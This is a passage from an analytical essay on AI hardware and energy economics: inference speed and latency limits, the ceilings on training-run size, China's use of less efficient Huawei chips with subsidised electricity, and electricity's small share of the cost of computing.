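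Each extra copy also needs memory for its own cache. Cannell later pointed out that if each copy needs a terabyte of cache, 1,000 copies need 1,000 terabytes. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache heavily, so a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 copies with 128,000 tokens each. SemiAnalysis reports in *AgentX InferenceXv3* that long conversations can still fill the fast memory, and operators then have to move caches to slower memory or solid-state drives.

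### How fast one copy can think

Real racks are slower than these calculations suggest. Epoch AI compared its estimates with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version, and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their rated bandwidth. Each token also took another 5 milliseconds, partly because chips had to wait for each other's results. For a lone user, reading the model would then take 2.9 milliseconds, and the extra 5 would bring the whole step to 7.9 milliseconds, or 127 tokens a second.

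Ten racks would cut the reading time to 0.3 milliseconds but leave the 5 milliseconds of delay, so the speed would rise to only 189 tokens a second. An unlimited number of racks would bring it to 200. Both speeds are optimistic, since signals take longer to travel between racks than within one.

Running a copy for a single user also takes a lot of energy per token. If the rack drew its full 132 kilowatts, that copy would use about 1,000 joules per token. Epoch AI estimates that a rack running a full batch with the best software produces 400,000 tokens a second, which works out to 0.33 joules per token. The actual difference would be smaller, because a mostly idle rack draws less power.

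Software can increase the speed further. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Epoch AI says the best versions triple the writing speed for a given number of users, which would give a single user about 380 tokens a second.

Operators can also serve more people from each rack by selling a slower service. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while meeting speed targets derived from the market. A megawatt can support fewer agents when each one has to run faster.

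One copy already writes faster than people read. Cannell put human intake at about five words a second over a lifetime, and even 35 tokens a second is around 26 words. This is far below the millionfold advantage some people infer from comparing chips with neurons. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calls that comparison sloppy. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second goes through about 16 million cycles during a 7.9-millisecond step.

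Different hardware could raise the limit. Cannell thought a large model could run much faster than a brain only on chips that combine memory and arithmetic. He estimated that such a chip's power use would rise in proportion to its speed, from 10 watts at the brain's speed to 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed.

### Training a bigger model

Ten times as many chips can run a model ten times as large, but they can't train one in the same time. By a common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each token takes about six operations per parameter, so

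training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

A model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the computation, so a developer with ten times the chips and the same schedule can make the model only about three times as large.

The improvement is even smaller when measured by prediction error. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) assumes that the part of the error that training can remove falls with the sixth root of computation, so halving that part would take 64 times as much computation. However, a small drop in error can accompany a large gain in what a model can do.

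Adding chips also doesn't add text to train on. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts a model in 2028 that is 24 times as large as one from 2026 and uses 15 times the computation. The 2028 model would have less than a quarter of the training data it should have. Developers may be able to make up some of the shortfall with AI-written text, but generating it uses more computation.

### The limits of one training run

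Training is easier to divide among chips than generating text is, because the whole training text already exists. Developers split it into batches, and for each batch the chips calculate how every parameter should change and update the model before starting the next. The batches therefore have to run one after another, as do the model's layers within each batch.

Larger batches reduce the number of steps up to a point, called the critical batch size. More tokens in a batch give a more precise estimate of how to change the parameters, but once the estimate is precise enough, adding more tokens hardly improves it.

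Erdil and Schneider-Joseph worked out how large a three-month training run could get:

1. Multiplying two matrices takes at least 4.5 microseconds on an A100, however small they are. With the time for exchanging results, they assumed 9 microseconds.
2. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs two such multiplications per block on the way forward and two on the way back. That makes 400 in sequence, or 3.6 milliseconds per batch.
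3. Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion batches. At 4 million tokens each, the model sees about 9 × 10^15 tokens.
4. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough text for a model with 430 trillion parameters, which takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train.

The number of chips doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. A developer with unlimited chips and power would still face the same limit.

Epoch AI made a similar estimate in 2024 and called the limit the "latency wall". It put the wall between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP for runs of up to nine months. It assumed much larger batches, of 60 million tokens or more, but also longer delays, because results pass through more network switches as more servers work together. With 16 servers sharing each multiplication, the delay is about 50 microseconds, or 400 microseconds for a full layer in both directions.

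Moving data becomes a problem much earlier. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes n³ multiplications but moves only about 3n² numbers. When developers spread the work over more GPUs, each GPU gets smaller matrices and has to move more data per operation. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices of about 900 rows to keep its arithmetic units busy. The matrices have to be even larger when data travels between GPUs, because those links are slower than memory.

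Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated many ways of dividing a training run among GPUs and looked for the size of run at which each GPU falls below 80% of the speed it could sustain alone. For three-month runs on H100s, this happened at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Adding GPUs beyond that point still helps, but less. By their estimates of how efficiency declines, ten times as many GPUs would do only about five times as much computation. If each GPU kept drawing the same power, every operation would take about twice as much energy.

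The largest training runs today are well below these limits. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have since trained larger models without publishing figures. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10^27 FLOP each for Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud, based on what 300 megawatts of chips could do in three months at 40% of their rated speed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is probably Mythos 5.

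| Training run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Mythos, informal estimates | 1 to 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Efficiency starts to fall on H100s | 2 × 10^28 |
| Latency wall, Epoch AI | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |
| Latency limit, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | 2 × 10^31 |
| Efficiency starts to fall with faster links and a tenth of the delay | 5 × 10^31 |
| Efficiency starts to fall on H100s if batches can grow much faster | 3 × 10^33 |

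Training computation has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in less than two years and the low end of the latency wall in about five. Newer hardware probably postpones the first date, because a GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs with fast links, while the H100 servers in the simulation connected only eight. However, a GB200 also processes data faster.

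The last row of the table shows how much depends on batch size, and developers have little public research on it to guide them. They may run out of money before either limit matters. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP on H100s would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

The same formulas show how much a developer could shorten a run of today's size. With the same batch size and number of layers, the largest possible run grows with the square of the time available. A run of 10^27 FLOP could therefore be shortened to about 20 days before efficiency dropped much. At 40% of rated speed, the 20-day run would need about 720,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's figure of 700,000 H100 equivalents for the New Carlisle site. A run of this size would take at least about 14 hours with any number of chips.

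### Training at several sites

A developer who can't get enough power in one place can divide a training run among several data centres. Each site processes part of every batch, and the sites exchange their results only once per batch. The constant traffic between layers stays within each site.

Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the distance between data centres would not be a serious obstacle to training. It imagined data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre around the United States. Synchronising them would take 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day training run could have about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that would allow a run of around 6 × 10^31 FLOP, far more than developers are likely to afford soon.

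The amount of data is harder to deal with. Sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters through a single modern network switch would take about 5 seconds per batch, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But companies can install more switches and fibre, which cost little compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected links between sites to support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP by 2030, and thought power would be the tighter constraint.

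Some practical evidence supports this. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in more than one data centre, though it is unclear how far apart they were. If they were in the same region, the training run would show that the method works at that distance, but not across a continent.

### Turning copies into ability

More copies of an AI are the easiest thing to get from more chips, so it matters how much a thousand copies can do that one can't. The simplest way to use them is to divide the work. *Agents running in parallel get there faster* describes research agents that read many web pages at once and coding agents that work on different parts of the same program. The agents that rewrote the WFDB package in seven programming languages could also divide their work easily, because each version could be written separately.

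Many projects don't divide so well. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, even a thousand agents can finish at most ten times as fast as one. The commenter who asked Cannell about 300 GPUs also doubted that 300 simultaneous thoughts would be worth much more than one if they all had to pass through a single working memory. Agents can each keep their own memory, but then someone has to spend time combining their results.

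Copies can also attempt the same task in different ways. This works well when a computer can check the answers, for example by running tests on a program. It helps less when all the copies share the same misunderstanding, or when only an expert can judge the work, since the expert then has more results to check.

The supply of copies is growing faster than the supply of computation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that agent capacity was growing 4.6-fold a year and 8-bit computing capacity 2.6-fold. At those rates, each unit of rated computation supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Faster memory probably explains part of this. Epoch AI had found in May that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips was growing 4.1-fold a year and their computing capacity 3.4-fold.

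Premise 2 therefore holds for work that many copies can share, and for training runs somewhat larger than today's. For either purpose, a developer with inefficient chips can buy more of them and pay the larger electricity bill. The premise fails for a single long chain of thought. If a problem takes 10 million tokens of reasoning and each step depends on the last, one rack running Kimi K2.6 at 127 tokens a second needs 22 hours, and a thousand racks would still need at least 14. The other 999 racks would be more useful for trying different approaches, if there are that many to try.

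## China's use of less efficient chips with more power

China offers the closest thing to a real test of whether more energy and hardware can make up for inefficient chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*, NVIDIA is allowed to sell its older H200 and H20 chips there, but not its Blackwell chips. Other restrictions keep Chinese manufacturers from getting the best chipmaking machines, so their chips do fewer operations per joule. But electricity is comparatively plentiful in China. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) say in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has.

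Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips. In a keynote speech for the company, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) said that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time. Huawei's strategy is therefore to use the manufacturing processes it can get and link very large numbers of chips into single machines.

### The CloudMatrix 384

In March 2025 Huawei launched a machine with 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, usually called the CloudMatrix 384 after the cloud service that runs on it. It fills 16 racks, 12 for the chips and 4 for the switches that connect them. Patel and colleagues estimate that each chip is about a third as fast as NVIDIA's GB200, but the machine has more than five times as many chips as NVIDIA's 72-chip rack. It also has 3.6 times as much memory as the rack and reads from memory 2.1 times as fast.

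Shilov, in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, puts its speed at 300,000 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and its power at 559 kilowatts, against 180,000 trillion and 145 kilowatts for the NVIDIA rack. A fair comparison is with enough GB200s to match its speed:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200s of equal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 120 |
| Power | 559 kW | 242 kW |
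| Energy per 16-bit operation | 1.9 × 10^-12 J | 0.8 × 10^-12 J |
| Electricity per year | 4.9 million kWh | 2.1 million kWh |
| Cost at 10 cents per kWh | $490,000 | $212,000 |

The CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation as the NVIDIA rack. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5, apparently because they assume that the NVIDIA rack draws less power.

The extra electricity costs $278,000 a year before cooling, or $1.4 million over five years. The research group Unemployment Labs estimates that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs cost about $70,000 each, so 120 of them would cost $8.4 million, six times as much. The extra electricity cost would hardly deter a buyer who cannot legally import them.

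The penalty is larger for training with 8-bit numbers, closer to a factor of 4.6. A GB200 doubles its speed at 8 bits, but the 910C has no circuits for the 8-bit floating-point formats that developers use in training. Huawei introduced those formats with its next chip.

### Huawei's 2026 systems

That next chip, the Ascend 950DT, is now in large-scale commercial use in a system called the Atlas 950. Huawei lists the power draw of a 64-chip cabinet as about 100 kilowatts. The table compares its rated efficiency, in trillions of operations per joule, with that of the older machines and NVIDIA's Rubin.

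| System | What the power figure covers | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | Chips and network | 0.54 | | |
| Atlas 950 | One cabinet, without the separate network cabinets | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| GB200 | One rack | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Rubin | Whole site, with cooling | 1.6 | 7.0 | 14 |

At 16 bits, the new cabinet appears to be less efficient than the CloudMatrix. The 100 kilowatts may be the maximum its power supply can deliver, in which case the cabinet normally draws less. But the figure also leaves out the network, which uses a lot of power in a machine this size.

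At 8-bit precision, a site full of NVIDIA's Rubin chips does about 12 times as many operations per joule as Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinet. One Rubin is also rated as fast as 19 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. The gap between Huawei's newest system and NVIDIA's has therefore widened considerably since 2025, mainly because NVIDIA made low-precision arithmetic much faster.

Huawei has done better on memory bandwidth. Its Atlas 950 cabinet reads 2.6 trillion bytes a second per kilowatt, while Nvidia's GB200 rack reads about 4 trillion, only about 1.5 times as much.

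Huawei expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than first planned. According to Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), a system with 4,096 of these chips will do 8 million trillion 8-bit operations a second. New optical connectors will replace 48,000 separate modules and save over 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. A CloudMatrix draws about 1,460 watts per chip in total, so better connectors can save a worthwhile amount of power but can't close a twelvefold gap.

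Efficiency gaps of 2 to 12 times are much smaller than the ones Cannell and Kokotajlo argued about. If the CloudMatrix had used 1,000 times as much energy per operation as the GB200, it would have drawn 242 megawatts and cost $212 million a year to run. China's experience doesn't show whether anyone could make up for inefficiency on that scale.

### Half-price electricity

Even a small gap led companies to complain. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) reports that firms such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent faced higher electricity costs with domestic chips after the Chinese government banned certain NVIDIA chips in September 2025. In November the *Financial Times* reported that local governments had increased subsidies and were cutting the energy bills of some of the largest data centres by up to half. The research firm Trivium China (2025) quotes the newspaper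 as explaining that several technology groups had complained to regulators about the cost of using less efficient chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* reports that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia could get 50% off the industrial price of electricity if they used domestic chips.

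At half price, the CloudMatrix's electricity would cost $245,000 a year, only 16% more than the GB200s' electricity at full price. Even with that discount, the owner of an Atlas 950 would pay about six times as much for electricity per operation as the owner of Rubins doing 8-bit work.

The subsidy moves part of the cost of energy from companies to local governments without reducing energy use. Local governments can afford this only while data centres use a modest share of their electricity. The subsidy also suggests that a twofold gap matters to large companies when they compare chips, even if it wouldn't stop them from building AI.

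### Training on Chinese and American chips

Chinese companies have trained several large models without NVIDIA's chips. The state-owned operator China Telecom trained TeleChat3, with 105 billion parameters, entirely on the older Ascend 910B, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026). In early December, China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active at a time. Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, an article in Chinese state media, says the company trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips and livestreamed the training system's status for three days.

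The strongest example is probably LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan released in June. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens using more than 50,000 Chinese chips from an unnamed maker. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two tests of software repair, but not Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It trailed Gemini and GPT-5.5 by a wide margin on some other tests.

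Most of China's best-known developers still used American chips, according to Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training starts, a program fills a model with random numbers in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished model. In tests on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, the group's method correctly identified the chip each time.

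| Model | Developer | Chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | Ascend 910C | Media reports |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | Unnamed Chinese chips | Meituan; no NVIDIA traces in the model |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | NVIDIA Blackwell | Traces in the model |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | NVIDIA Blackwell | Traces in the model; US government |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | NVIDIA Blackwell | Traces in the model |
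| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | NVIDIA Blackwell | Traces in the model |
| Newest readable Qwen and GLM models | Alibaba, Zhipu | NVIDIA Hopper, the generation before Blackwell | Traces in the model |

The traces show which kind of chip created a model's starting values. Developers could have moved the training to other hardware afterwards, though this seems unlikely. The traces also can't show where the chips were. The US government says Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026).

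Electricity costs don't explain why these developers preferred NVIDIA. China Telecom's 8,192 Ascend chips have the same rated 16-bit speed as about 2,560 GB200s, and Unemployment Labs estimates that Moonshot needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months to train Kimi K3. The Ascends would draw about 12 megawatts, compared with 5 for the GB200s, which would add roughly $16,000 a day that Moonshot could surely have paid. If Moonshot trained the model with 8-bit numbers, it would have needed about twice as many Ascends, but Meituan's cluster was several times larger than that.

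### Running models on Chinese chips

Chinese chips have had more success in inference. DeepSeek optimised its V4 models to run on Huawei's hardware, and on 1 December it published the software it uses to do so. Based on figures in Global Times, each user received 138 tokens a second, and one Ascend card earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. At 1,460 watts, the card would use 15 cents of electricity an hour, less than 1% of its revenue, so even a chip that used no power would save DeepSeek only 15 cents an hour.

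In December, MiniMax reported results for M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters. According to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*, an Ascend 950DT produced 1,589 tokens a second while giving each user 100 tokens a second. This matched the speed of smaller models on NVIDIA's GB300 and beat every GB200 result in the comparison, though the Ascend has 13% of the GB300's peak 4-bit speed and half its memory and bandwidth.

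One reason is that inference often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Another is that M4's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, uses only about 0.2% of the data in its calculations. At about 1,560 watts per chip, the Ascend used roughly 1 joule per token. A GB200 draws around 2,000 watts in its rack, so on these figures the Chinese chip used no more energy per token than the American ones. But the same model would presumably run faster on NVIDIA's chips too, so MiniMax's result shows that better algorithms can make up for a worse chip and doesn't show that the Ascend itself is efficient.

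Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* describes a 2025 paper in which Huawei's CloudMatrix produced more tokens per unit of rated speed than NVIDIA's hardware did. This measures how well software used the chips, not their energy efficiency. The CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much energy per rated operation as a GB200, so it would need to produce 2.3 times as many tokens per unit of rated speed to match the GB200's energy per token.

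### The shortage of chips

Huawei's main problem is making enough chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered more than 100,000 Ascend chips in 2024 but had received fewer than 30,000 by July, according to Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains AI Model Using Domestic Chips*. Two years later, Huawei admitted that it still could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

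Even the existing supply of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips depended heavily on foreign factories. Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made most of the silicon for them. Huawei had bought about $500 million of this silicon through another company, despite sanctions. TSMC's 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon from which Huawei assembles its chips, were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, was expanding quickly but produced too many faulty chips.

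Huawei also relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator. According to Patel and colleagues, it stockpiled 13 million stacks from Samsung before the United States banned such sales, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Huawei has since developed its own. Xu promised 144 gigabytes for each Ascend 950DT, but the chips in the Atlas 950 have 96. Huawei doesn't explain the reduction, but it may be short of memory, which is scarce worldwide.

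Old manufacturing processes make each chip both slower and less efficient, so the same computation takes more silicon as well as more electricity. China can supply the electricity much more easily than the silicon, but extra power can't make up for a lack of silicon. According to Global Times, the country had 2,592 million trillion FLOP/s of AI computing capacity in September. If that is a 16-bit figure, this capacity would draw about 4.8 gigawatts at the CloudMatrix's efficiency and 2.1 gigawatts at the GB200's. The difference is 2.7 gigawatts. China has added that much generating capacity about every two weeks on average since 2011, though solar and wind farms don't deliver their full capacity all the time.

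Software and reliability also put Chinese chips at a disadvantage in training. A government research institute cited in Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026) says relatively closed chip designs and software make it costly to move a model from one kind of chip to another. China Telecom and Huawei had to adapt both Xing4.1 and their training system to the 910C, which is weak at some kinds of arithmetic. These changes raised training speed by 15% to 30%.

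Large machines also have more parts that can fail. The CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers to connect its chips. NVIDIA had announced a similar design with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei claims in *Showcasing AI-Driven Grid Transformation* (2026) that the Atlas 950 runs ten times as long between failures, but doesn't say which system it used for comparison. China Telecom didn't disclose failure rates for TeleChat3, so it is hard to judge how much time is lost to failures.

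MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, rated M4 only 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. Developers have used foreign data centres to get around this. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such centres could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

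American rules that took effect on 19 November target this route. They require export licences for advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and restrict large data centres abroad that serve Chinese customers. If the rules work, developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot may have to train their next models on domestic chips. Those models would be better evidence than the models of 2026 of how well Chinese hardware can replace NVIDIA's.

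## Energy's share of the cost of computing

The extra electricity for Huawei's CloudMatrix costs far less than the chips, and American data centres also spend much more on equipment than on power. The ratio between the two determines how much a buyer pays for inefficiency. In its simplest form, the cost of an hour of computing is

hourly cost = equipment price ÷ hours of useful life + power × electricity price

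The energy share is the cost of the electricity divided by this total.

### What an hour of computing costs

In 2026 Epoch AI modelled the costs of a typical American data centre with 1 gigawatt of GB200 racks, owned by a large cloud company and powered from the grid. Owning and running it costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, cooling and other overheads add 14% to consumption, and the computing equipment averages 71% of its full power. Each GB200 needs 2,090 watts of computing equipment, so the costs per GPU are:

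| | Calculation | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $8.5 million × 0.00209 MW ÷ 8,760 hours | $2.03 |
| Electricity | 2.09 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × $0.0834 | $0.14 |
| Everything else | | $1.89 |

The energy share is therefore 7%. Servers and networks make up most of the rest, along with buildings, maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water.

The simple formula leaves out the cost of capital. A company that spreads the price of a server over five years counts 20% of it each year, but it also has to pay lenders and shareholders for the use of their money. Epoch AI therefore counts 24% of the price of servers and networks as a yearly cost, and 13% of the price of buildings, which last longer.

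Other recent figures give similar results. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the price of a 72-GPU NVIDIA rack at about $3 million, or $4.5 million with its share of the data centre. Running it costs $190,000 a year, including $105,000 for electricity. Over five years, without interest, electricity is 9.6% of the total cost of buying and running the rack. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a 1-gigawatt data centre costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Over five years, again without interest, operating costs are 7% to 11% of the total, and electricity is only part of them.

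The share was about the same a few years ago. In 2022, Kokotajlo put it at under 10%. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated about 10% for an A100, which rented for around $1 an hour and used perhaps 1 kilowatt with its supporting equipment and cooling. In Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), chips cost roughly ten times as much as power, so power is about 9% of the two combined.

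The small differences between these numbers come mostly from different assumptions. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and constant full power, the GB200 in Epoch AI's model would use 24 cents of electricity an hour, or 11% of the total cost. Chips now do far more operations per joule and per dollar than they did in 2022, so energy's share of the cost has barely changed.

Customers who rent hardware may think even less about electricity. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* notes that a year's on-demand rent for one of these racks is more than the full cost of building it and running it for a year. Electricity is therefore at most about 2% of what the customer pays.

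### What inefficiency adds to the bill

Suppose a chip uses k times as much energy as another but costs the same. If the energy share was s, equipment still costs 1 − s of the original total, while electricity now costs s × k. The total becomes

relative cost = 1 + s(k − 1)

| Energy use per operation | s = 7% | s = 10% | s = 50% | s = 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.07 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
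| 10 times | 1.6 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| 100 times | 7.9 | 10.9 | 50.5 | 92 |
| 1,000 times | 71 | 101 | 501 | 920 |

At energy's current share of the cost of computing, doubling a chip's energy use raises that cost by only 7%. Kokotajlo was right that this gives chip designers a lot of freedom. A change that makes equipment 1% cheaper is worth making even if it raises electricity use by 13%. The price of power also matters little when companies choose where to build, since free electricity would save them only 7%. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares a 100-megawatt site in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates and finds similar total costs, though individual items differ.

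But the formula applies only if the inefficient machine needs no extra equipment. Software that takes ten times as many operations to get the same result needs ten times as many chips and ten times the electricity, so the cost rises tenfold regardless of energy's share of it. With old chips, the cost increase usually falls between these two cases, because the chips are slower as well as less efficient, but also cheaper to buy.

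The formula also understates the cost of power because a chip that draws ten times the power needs a larger substation and more cooling, which both count as equipment. For the $4.5 million rack, $1.5 million goes to things other than the rack itself. If all of that grew with power use, and if Epoch AI's annual charges applied, electricity and the equipment for delivering it would make up 27% of the cost. Using ten times the energy would multiply the cost by 3.4 instead of 1.6. This is an upper estimate, because some of the $1.5 million probably pays for things that don't depend on power, such as networking.

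### What would raise the share

Electricity becomes a larger part of the cost if chips get cheaper relative to the power they draw. The table shows how much power NVIDIA hardware draws per $1,000 of its price. The first three rows use figures from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in 2023 dollars, and the last uses the $3 million price of a current rack.

| System | Year | Power | Price | Watts per $1,000 |
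|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 V100s | 2017 | 3.5 kW | $183,000 | 19 |
| 8 A100s | 2020 | 6.5 kW | $226,000 | 29 |
| 8 H100s | 2023 | 11 kW | $349,000 | 32 |
| 72 GB200s | 2024 | 132 kW | $3 million | 44 |

Power per dollar has grown by about 13% a year. The cost per megawatt in Epoch AI's model also fell, from $10.8 million in an earlier version with H100s to $8.5 million, though part of the drop comes from updated cost data. If power per dollar kept growing at 13% a year, and buildings and other costs fell at the same rate as chip costs, electricity would take about 22 years to grow from 7% of the total cost to half.

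Prices could fall faster than that if chip makers faced more competition, because a chip's price includes profits as well as manufacturing costs. TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's chips, had a gross margin of 59% in the second quarter of 2022. A price war could lower prices without any improvement in manufacturing, and the chips would use as much electricity as before.

Longer-lasting equipment would also raise energy's share of the cost, but by less. Operators now retire chips after a few years partly because newer ones are so much better. If progress slowed, as Dettmers expects, old chips would be worth running for longer. Epoch AI's data centre would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted three years, but only $7 billion if it lasted seven. Electricity costs $0.59 billion a year in both cases, so its share would rise from 4.5% to 8.4%.

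Electricity wouldn't be the main cost even if chips lasted forever. The difference between those two totals implies that the servers and networks cost about $30 billion. At an interest rate of 6% to 8%, financing them would still cost around $2 billion a year. Buildings, electricity and other running costs would bring the annual total above $3 billion, so energy's share would stay below 20%.

Electricity may also get more expensive. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that data centres caused up to a quarter of the increase. If a data centre's whole electricity bill rose by 76%, energy would go from 7% to about 12% of its total costs, and those costs would rise by 5%.

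Electricity from new power plants can cost even more. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that electricity from natural gas would cost 14.3 cents per kilowatt-hour at an American site with 500,000 GPUs and 20.8 cents at one with 24,000. The higher price would raise energy's share of the cost of computing to about 16%. The estimate for the larger site ranges from 10 to 18 cents as the price of gas rises from about $3 to $13 per million British thermal units.

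None of these increases would make electricity the largest cost on its own. Only a collapse in chip prices could do that.

### If chips became a hundred times cheaper

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think energy is a harder problem than manufacturing. They consider a collapse in chip costs unlikely but possible through much larger production, longer-lasting factory machines, and better designs, perhaps made with AI's help. But the physics of transistors limits energy efficiency, so they argue that electricity will become the dominant cost if manufacturing costs fall by a factor of 100 or more.

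The table starts with $100 of computing, of which electricity makes up 10%.

| Change | Equipment | Electricity | Total | Energy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90 | $10 | $100 | 10% |
| Equipment 10 times cheaper | $9 | $10 | $19 | 53% |
| Equipment 100 times cheaper | $0.90 | $10 | $10.90 | 92% |
| Equipment 1,000 times cheaper | $0.09 | $10 | $10.09 | 99% |
| Equipment 100 times cheaper, energy use 10 times lower | $0.90 | $1 | $1.90 | 53% |
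| Equipment 100 times cheaper, energy use 100 times lower | $0.90 | $0.10 | $1 | 10% |

Making equipment 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost of computing only about ninefold, and free equipment would cut it tenfold. In their forecast, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the cost of running a human-equivalent AI has to fall by five orders of magnitude, and cheaper equipment could provide only one of those five.

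They gave cheap energy less than a 1% chance of providing the whole improvement, since even free fusion power would leave the cost of transmission lines and cabling. They thought a transistor efficient enough to provide it was just as unlikely. Circuits that need fewer transistors per operation looked more promising to them, with perhaps a sevenfold gain in 15 years at the recent pace. They were more than 99% certain that if AI as cheap as human labour exists by 2043, the reason will be that AI systems need far fewer operations.

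Their arithmetic is correct, but the 92% case requires chips to get 100 times cheaper without becoming any more efficient. Over the six years from the V100 server to the H100 server, operations per dollar rose 8.4-fold and operations per watt rose 4.8-fold. Cost improved faster than efficiency, as their argument predicts, but only by a factor of 1.7. They also expected both cost and efficiency to improve 10- to 100-fold in the following 10 to 20 years. If both improve about equally, the energy share stays near 10%.

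A high energy share can also result from computing becoming cheap, so it isn't bad in itself. If everything except electricity became 100 times cheaper, an hour on a GB200 would cost 16 cents instead of $2.03. Electricity would account for 88% of the 16 cents, but an AI that needed ten such GPUs would cost $1.60 an hour to run instead of $20.

Even if chips and buildings were free, the price of electricity would limit how much computation an AI could use while remaining cheaper than a worker. Today, $25 an hour pays for 12 GB200s. With free chips and buildings, it would pay for the electricity of about 177, allowing 14 times as much computation. That would be plenty if human-equivalent AI needs a few dozen GPUs, but far too little if it needs a million. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's pessimism about electricity depends on their very high estimate of how many operations a person's work takes.

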